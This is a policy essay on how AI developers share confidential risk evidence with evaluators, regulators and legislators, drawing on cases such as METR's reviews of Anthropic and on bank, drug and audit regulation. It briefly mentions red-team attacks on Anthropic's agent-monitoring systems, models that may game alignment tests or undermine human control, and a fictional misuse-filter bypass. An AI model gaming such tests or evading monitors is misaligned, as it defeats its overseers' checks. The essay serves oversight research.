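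A breach can also make companies less willing to share information. In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of the largest American banks, learned that someone had been reading its email. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had used one administrator account to reach a number of others, and had accessed information that banks had supplied. Sagalow (2025) writes that the breach dated back to May 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly paused some electronic sharing with the agency. Developers could react the same way to a breach at the EU's AI Office, though they would still be legally required to give it information.

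Hackers sometimes alter the documents they leak. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents about their COVID-19 vaccines. On January 15, 2021, the EMA announced that the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. After a closer investigation, the EMA said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined material from different mailboxes and added their own titles.

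A cryptographic commitment would help only partly against a misleading leak. If someone published an altered version of the dissenting memo at Marlow, the invented developer, Marlow could prove that the text was false, but only by releasing the real memo. The commitment would not help if the leaker published authentic messages in a misleading order.

### Staff who take secrets with them

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of US audit firms and keeps secret which audits it plans to check. In 2013, it found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected deficient. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) describes how Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor, later downloaded confidential inspection material before leaving for a job at KPMG. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, helped Sweet get more and then joined KPMG too.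 A third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked inspection plans to Holder while seeking a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the plans to review the paperwork for at least seven bank audits before the inspectors arrived.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty for misusing PCAOB data and for cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). In April 2022, the PCAOB (2022) fined the firm's former head of auditing $100,000 for failing to act after a subordinate reported that staff had the data.

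The criminal cases failed after a federal appeals court held in 2022, in another case, that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not government property. Prosecutors had relied on a fraud law that covers only the theft of property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the government then conceded that its evidence was insufficient, and the court sent two convictions back for dismissal. In March 2024, a judge threw out Holder's convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). She had already served eight months in prison. The legal point remains contested, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* argues that a later Supreme Court ruling confirms that confidential government information is property.

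Regulators therefore cannot be sure this fraud law will deter an employee from leaking their inspection plans. Such a leak would also matter in AI, because an auditor's random sample of transcripts is a useful check only if the developer does not know in advance which transcripts the auditor will pick.

### Subpoenas and records requests

In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general used the state's law against deceptive trade practices to order OpenAI to hand over documents about the Hugging Face break-in. The order, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. One is for the identity of every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and another is for all documents about those concerns. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request for names has no date limit.

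The demand covers far more than the summaries that California's AI law entitles the state to receive. It includes drafts and lets OpenAI black out only legally privileged text. OpenAI could ask a court to narrow the demand. If Marlow received a similar subpoena, it would have to name the researcher who wrote the memo, even if it had promised staff that objections would stay anonymous.

Outside organisations can receive subpoenas too. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI sent them to groups that supported stricter AI rules. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of these groups, said OpenAI had demanded communications with California lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. He called this intimidation. An evaluator with notes on several developers could face a similar demand from one of them, or from someone suing them.

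Sharing a document with outsiders can also weaken a company's argument for keeping it out of court. After a 2019 breach exposed data on about 106 million people, Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. The bank refused, arguing that Mandiant had prepared it for the lawsuits, but in 2020 a court ordered it to hand the report over. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same work. The court also considered how widely the bank had shared the report. Willkie (2020) lists the recipients as about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm.

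Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to limit who received such reports and to consider whether they needed a report at all. If an AI developer followed this advice, reviewers would have less to read. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less damaging precaution, in which evaluators agree to tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

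Government recipients also have to answer requests from the public. In one such request, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) cites the basic rule that federal agencies must release information unless an exemption applies or another law forbids it. CAISI is part of the federal government, so this rule applies to records that developers share with it. However, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would cover many of those records.

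These exemptions do not let agencies withhold records from Congress. The letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic was only a request, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a member could read a confidential passage aloud.

### Working out what a redaction hides

Suppose Marlow redacts the share of computing power it used for its new training stage, but still reports 70% for initial training and 12% for all other stages combined. A rival can subtract these from 100% and learn that the new stage took 18%. Readers with differently redacted versions of the report can also compare them to recover what was redacted.

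People can also reveal confidential information in conversation. In its guidance on confidential information, METR (2026) warns staff that confirming they do not have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". If an employee denied having access to three companies' unreleased models but refused to comment on a fourth, a listener could guess that the employee had access to the fourth company's model. METR gives its staff standard answers to sensitive questions and has them practise in mock interviews. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which screens outside meeting rooms may display, and betting on prediction markets about subjects staff may have inside knowledge of.

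This kind of inference gives developers a legitimate reason to redact some harmless-looking numbers. They could also use it as an excuse to redact too much, so a reviewer should ask which secret each redacted number would reveal.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking a document in a given period. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

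1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 recipients and 39% with 50. If better security reduced each recipient's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak with 50 recipients would fall to about 5%. Making each recipient ten times less likely to leak therefore reduces the risk about as much as removing nine out of ten recipients.

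Leaks are unlikely to be independent, though. Ieremenko had hacked companies that distribute press releases before targeting EDGAR, so one attacker threatened several holders of the same kind of information. If 50 recipients all stored a document on one system, and the only risk were a 1% chance of a breach there, the chance of a leak would be 1% rather than 39%, but a single breach would expose every copy. The formula also leaves out what happens after the first leak, and at the PCAOB the first leak led to others.

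The harm depends on which document leaks. Marlow could accept a 39% chance of its sign-off leaking, because it would lose almost nothing. A 5% chance could be far too high for the eleven pages on making a pathogen, because they might stay dangerous for years. The sixth method of beating the misuse filter falls between the two, because it is most dangerous until engineers block it.

Developers' own staff can leak documents too. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so six outside readers would increase the number of people with access by at most 3%. If those six read the reports on Anthropic's premises, hackers would have no extra copy to steal.

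### What safeguards cost the reviewer

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it costs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on site | The recipient has no copy to lose | Checking a detail later means another visit |
| Company laptops and activity logs | The company can notice unusual copying | The company can see what the reviewer is investigating |
| Vetting | It can exclude people with obvious conflicts or poor security habits | Work starts later, and the company may reject its critics |
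| Cooling-off periods | Secrets go out of date before a reviewer joins a rival | Fewer people will want the job |
| Marked copies | The owner can trace a leaked copy to its recipient | Recipients may find it harder to confirm that they have the same text |
| Splitting the record | One leak exposes only part of it | Nobody may see how the parts fit together |

Charnock and colleagues say a company can keep its secrets inside by having lawyers review a reviewer's notes or by storing the notes with a third party. They also warn that too much control by the developer could undermine the reviewer's independence. If Marlow's lawyers could delete a line from the notes, the reviewer might have no record of that finding when writing the report. It would be safer to let the lawyers keep the notes on site but not change them.

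Cooling-off periods suit secrets that go out of date quickly. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at banks they have examined. A similar rule at the PCAOB would have made Sweet's list of that year's inspections nearly useless to KPMG by the time Sweet could start work there. It would not have stopped Wada, who leaked plans before getting a job. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

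The owner marks copies by making a small change to each one, such as a different word or an extra space. The copies then no longer match a single cryptographic commitment. Marlow could put the mark on a cover page and leave the text identical, but a leaker could remove the page. Marks also do little to catch someone who describes a document in their own words.

Splitting the record could defeat the purpose of a review. At Marlow, at least one independent person needs to read both the training settings and the memo. METR divides information internally by giving each unreleased model an animal codename and showing its answers only to the researchers who test it. This limits what a leak can expose but leaves fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

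### When an NDA cannot forbid disclosure

Whistleblower laws override some promises of secrecy. They mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or serious danger to an authority, and offer much less protection to those who go to the press.

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from using contracts to silence certain safety staff. It protects employees, so an outside reviewer probably could not rely on it. Other US laws also cover outsiders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields a person from liability under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. SEC rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. So if Marlow told investors that nobody had questioned its virus test, a reviewer who had read the memo could tell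 the SEC.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees. People who report such a breach to the authorities do not violate a duty of confidentiality if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

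These laws leave a large gap, because a company can make a reckless decision without breaking the law. Marlow's memo alleges no violation, so a reviewer who only thought the release unwise would have little protection for telling a regulator.

A contract can fill some of this gap. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements with evaluators should expressly preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators already have. They note that developers may want notice before an evaluator reports something, which could delay or discourage a report. If Marlow's NDA required 30 days' notice, a reviewer who found on March 12 that the sixth method still worked could not warn a regulator until April 11, more than two weeks after Marlow's deadline for blocking the method. An agreement could instead name the authorities that a reviewer may contact immediately about any serious danger, without the developer's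 permission.

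## Does private disclosure weaken public accountability?

So far, private disclosure has mostly added to what the public knows about how AI developers judge risk, because reviewers have published their criticisms along with their conclusions. But it can also replace evidence that outsiders could check. In December 2026, Anthropic refused to show a British parliamentary committee the evidence behind a published review, but acknowledged that this made the review hard to verify.

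### Two claims

Supporters of private tiers claim that the tiers add scrutiny, because the material would otherwise have stayed secret. In their view, the public gains when a reviewer reads it, even if the reviewer can publish only conclusions.

Critics claim that private disclosure replaces publication. A company under pressure to publish its evidence can instead show it to a sympathetic reader and tell everyone else that an independent expert has checked it. The public then sees less of the evidence but is more reassured, because the company benefits from the reviewer's credibility.

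The disagreement is about how much the company would have published without a private tier. Nobody can observe this, but there is indirect evidence to look for.

| Evidence | If private tiers add scrutiny | If they replace publication |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes after reviews begin | As much as before, or more | Less evidence and more endorsements |
| The reviewer's disagreements | The reviewer publishes them | They stay private or come out softened |
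| How the company describes the review | Much as the reviewer does | As more thorough or independent than it was |
| Requests from other people with a good reason to see the record | The company gives them access too | The company refuses, and offers the review instead |

The evidence from Anthropic mostly favours the supporters on the first two rows. The company published a long risk report in August 2026, almost a year after METR's first review, so it had not stopped publishing its reasoning. METR also published serious criticism, including a finding that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The last two rows look worse for Anthropic.

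Each claim can be true of a different part of the same record. Marlow, the fictional developer, would never publish the eleven pages on making a pathogen, so showing them to a biosecurity specialist is a clear gain. But Marlow could easily publish the number of times it ran the virus test. If it showed that number only to a reviewer, the private tier would have replaced publication.

### What privacy makes possible

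People write more frankly for a small readership. Anthropic's two accounts of its research speed-up, which Brinsa compared, support this, since the private account was franker. But that account contained little that was dangerous to publish, so the example makes a weak case for secrecy.

The better argument for private disclosure is that it lets outsiders examine what a developer would not open to the public. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal agents. No developer would have invited the public to do that, and publishing the weaknesses before engineers had fixed them would have been reckless. It is fairly clear that without a private tier, nobody outside the company would have examined these systems. Private access can also correct a public impression, as it did when Jurkovic and colleagues read the withheld examples of Anthropic's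 monitoring.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. That is a worthwhile aim, but achieving it would do nothing to close the gap in understanding between evaluators and everyone else.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, offers an argument for closing that second gap in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be shown false, and Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, are too vague for that. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment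 test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

Cotra wants outside evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding several ways to test each one and publishing as much of the data as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

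Cotra describes three benefits:

1. **Companies would learn from each other.** Before the industry can agree on safety standards, each developer needs to know what the others do in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details privately, so they mostly learn from published papers and reports. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' reports for this purpose, and says the reports are usually not detailed enough to help much.
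2. **Outside scientists could take part.** A private exchange between companies might provide the first benefit, but it would exclude people who work elsewhere. Those people would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, and they have much less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed.
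3. **Outsiders could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. Publishing the evidence and methods would expose weak work, and would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must sometimes redact intellectual property. METR's investigators described their methods in their report on the Hugging Face break-in but did not share their prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as its authors can.

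METR's November report on Anthropic fell far short of that standard because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the most informative evidence. METR published both reports within about ten weeks, so its attitude to openness is unlikely to explain the difference. The second report covered more sensitive material, which Anthropic could redact.

The strongest reply to Cotra is that if rivals learn from published reports, they will learn how to train models faster as well as how to monitor them. Copying a monitoring technique probably makes the world safer, but copying a training method may shorten the time available to prepare for dangerous models. This is a good reason to publish much more about safeguards than about training.

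Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding results that reveal no method, though some results are hard to separate from the methods behind them. A chart of the gains from each training change might be both the best evidence about future risk and the most useful page for a competitor.

Another reply is that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and might stop if evaluators insisted on publishing everything. The public would then lose the evaluators' conclusions too. This constrains METR today, but it would matter much less if the law gave evaluators a right of access, as Illinois will give its auditors from 2028.

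### Gyges's case against METR

Cotra's third benefit would matter most if METR were not independent enough to be trusted. SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the role that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in September. Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators, named METR as an example and compared the arrangement with the supervisors who work inside banks.

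Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit for lack of independence.

Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, their main product. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

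Other critics have raised similar concerns. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and staff that link AI companies, charities and many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

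To avoid the most direct conflicts of interest, METR refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its rules do not cover a foundation whose donors own shares in a developer. METR's supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. People in the industry say that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to testing models. This explains the ties to developers, but a reader still has reason to worry about their effect.

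METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called one of its reports "far from adequate" or drawn attention to its redactions. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what a reviewer left out, and METR has admitted that its relationships with companies influenced some of its judgement calls.

Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. That is enough people to investigate a well-chosen question, as METR did when it found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but too few to keep watch over the whole company, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does.

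Amodei's comparison with banking gave METR's work more authority than METR had claimed for it. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. However, Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the comparison.

Gyges's objection about authority has no good answer under the present terms. METR can publish its opinion, which may embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Voluntary access for government testers has the same weakness. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI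 presented its first embedded assessments as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and did not mention the stronger promise its chief executive had made.

### How a dependent reviewer can help and mislead

A reviewer with divided loyalties can still provide useful information. Suppose 20 of every 100 planned releases are unsafe, and a reviewer detects 16 of them and never objects to a safe release. If the reviewer reports every problem it finds, it passes 80 safe releases and 4 unsafe ones, so a release it passes has a 4 in 84 chance of being unsafe, or about 5%.

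Suppose the reviewer wants to be invited back and keeps quiet about half of the problems it finds. It passes 12 unsafe releases along with the 80 safe ones, so the chance that a passed release is unsafe rises to 12 in 92, or about 13%. That is still lower than the 20% risk with no review. But people who believe the reviewer is fully independent will think the risk is 5%, and may accept a release they would have opposed if they had known the risk was 13%.

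The review adds scrutiny but also gives the company more credit than it deserves. Publishing the evidence would help because other experts could catch some of the problems the reviewer ignored. Stricter rules on independence would also help. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the companies. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

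Anthropic has started to use several evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture may bring skills that METR lacks, but it announced a business partnership with Anthropic in 2025, which is the kind of tie the letter warns against.

The forum also has a detailed independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. Disclosure does little about this leverage, because an evaluator with no financial conflict can still worry about being shut out. A fixed term that the company could not end early would give the evaluator more freedom, at least until the term was nearly over.

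### Anthropic and the Commons committee

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been examining AI safety for some weeks before METR published its report on Anthropic. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a hearing on October 13. Possible questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing.

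On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's full report. He also asked for the basis of each redaction and was willing to accept the missing material in another form (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). The deadline was December 4.

Anthropic refused that day. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, so Anthropic could not give the committee the report or the redacted material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each one.

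The same day, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. His new request was for a confidential copy by December 11. There was no public sign of an answer by December 5.

The second request tests the two claims much better than the first, which Anthropic could refuse by arguing that rivals might eventually see whatever it sent. If Anthropic now grants confidential access, the private tier will expand to include people who answer to voters. If it refuses again, it will be asking the committee to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence METR considered most important.

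Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The criticism is only partly fair, because helping every developer move faster could make the public less safe. But this is a much stronger argument against publication than against letting a few legislators read a document under supervision.

Anthropic has reason to worry about a leak. In 2018, another Commons committee compelled a visiting American software executive to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them. Parliamentary privilege protects such publication from lawsuits, so Anthropic could not rely on an NDA as it can with METR.

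Letting committee members or an expert adviser read the report at Anthropic's London office would be safer than giving them a copy. Anthropic could also group the redactions and explain the reason for each group, which would reveal very little. Refusing that explanation is harder to justify than refusing the report.

### Rejection letters for new drugs

Drug regulation provides a direct measure of how much companies leave out when they describe a regulator's private findings. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public mostly relied on the company's announcement.

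Peter Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA, so they could read the letters it sends companies when it does not approve a new drug. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (BMJ, 2015), they examined 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

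| Content of the letters | Number in the letters | Number with a match in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial on safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

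Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's statements. Press releases are short and always omit some detail, so the 14% figure does not by itself show that companies were hiding things. But a higher death rate takes only one sentence to report, so length is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

The study is most relevant to confidential filings, such as the Model Reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only the company's own summary of these filings, and nobody else is expected to publish an account of the full text. The comparison is imperfect, because an FDA letter contains a regulator's criticisms while a Model Report contains the company's own argument. A company has less reason to omit its own favourable reasoning from a summary, but just as much reason to omit a failed test.

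The study applies less well to METR's reviews because METR writes its own conclusions, but it suggests that a reviewer's right to publish is worth protecting. If only Anthropic had reported METR's findings, readers might have heard little more than that METR agreed the risk was low.

Ignorance of a safety problem is also more dangerous with AI than with drugs. An unapproved drug stays off the market, so patients have some protection even if they never learn what was wrong with it. When a developer releases a model despite a reviewer's doubts, people are exposed to the risk immediately.

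The FDA has since changed its practice. In July 2025, it published more than 200 of the letters, all for products it later approved. These were the less revealing cases, because the companies had already dealt with the problems. In September 2025, it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them. It redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

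A regulator can therefore publish its criticisms even in an industry full of valuable secrets, and can make the redactions itself. The AI Office could similarly publish its objections to a Model Report without publishing the report. METR would find it harder to follow the FDA's example. A drug company must apply to the FDA to sell a new medicine in the United States, but an AI developer that dislikes publicity can stop inviting an evaluator. It is also unclear whether FDA staff now write less frankly because they expect the public to read their letters.

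### Audit findings that stay private for a year

American law uses secrecy to reward audit firms for fixing problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects these firms, publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. The board also examines each firm's quality controls, such as staff training and supervision, but it must keep its criticisms of them private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

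Before Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another and published the results, including weaknesses in quality control. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010) compared the two systems by looking at whether audit firms gained or lost clients after a report appeared. Clients seemed to respond to the old peer reviews but not to the PCAOB's reports. Lennox and Pittman concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality of audit firms under the new system, even though its inspectors were independent of the profession.

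The study measured what clients learned, not whether audits improved. Private criticism could have made firms better without their clients learning anything. The result is therefore good evidence that secrecy reduces what the public knows, but only weak evidence about whether it reduces safety.

*PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Albert Nagy, 2014) examined cases in which the PCAOB published its criticisms of audit firms' quality control because the firms had not fixed the problems within a year. It found that the firms lost market share after publication, which suggests that the threat of publication gives firms a real incentive to meet the deadline. Some of the loss may have been a reaction to the firms' failure to fix the problems, though, since publication revealed that failure along with the original criticism.

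Even when a regulator carries out its threat to publish criticisms, the public can wait years to see them. The PCAOB finished its report on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, in May 2008, but did not publish its criticisms of the firm's quality controls until October 2011.

An AI evaluator could use the same incentive with much shorter deadlines. Anthropic fixed one weakness in its monitoring in less than a day, and Marlow gave itself 14 days to block the sixth method of bypassing its misuse filter. A year would be far too long for either fix, and a company might release several more capable models in that time.

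The audit rule would also suit AI badly because problems fixed on time stay secret permanently. An evaluator could instead agree to keep a weakness in a safeguard private until the company had fixed it or the deadline had passed, and then publish it in either case. The company would no longer be rewarded with permanent secrecy, but it could still show that it had acted quickly.

Someone also has to decide whether a repair is good enough. Even though the PCAOB has legal powers over the firms it inspects, KPMG used leaked inspection plans to improve its results. An evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill would find it much harder to reject an inadequate repair.

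Some faults in a decision record can't be repaired. If a reviewer found in May that Marlow's leaders had ignored the dissenting memo, Marlow could answer the memo and rerun the virus test. But customers would have been using the model since March, and keeping the finding private would only hide the mistake from people deciding whether to trust Marlow's next release.

Deadlines could still help with material that is sensitive mainly because it is new. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 may be of little use to rivals two years later, but outside scientists could still use them to check whether METR judged the evidence correctly. In the letter to the committee, White did not say whether or when Anthropic would publish the redacted material.
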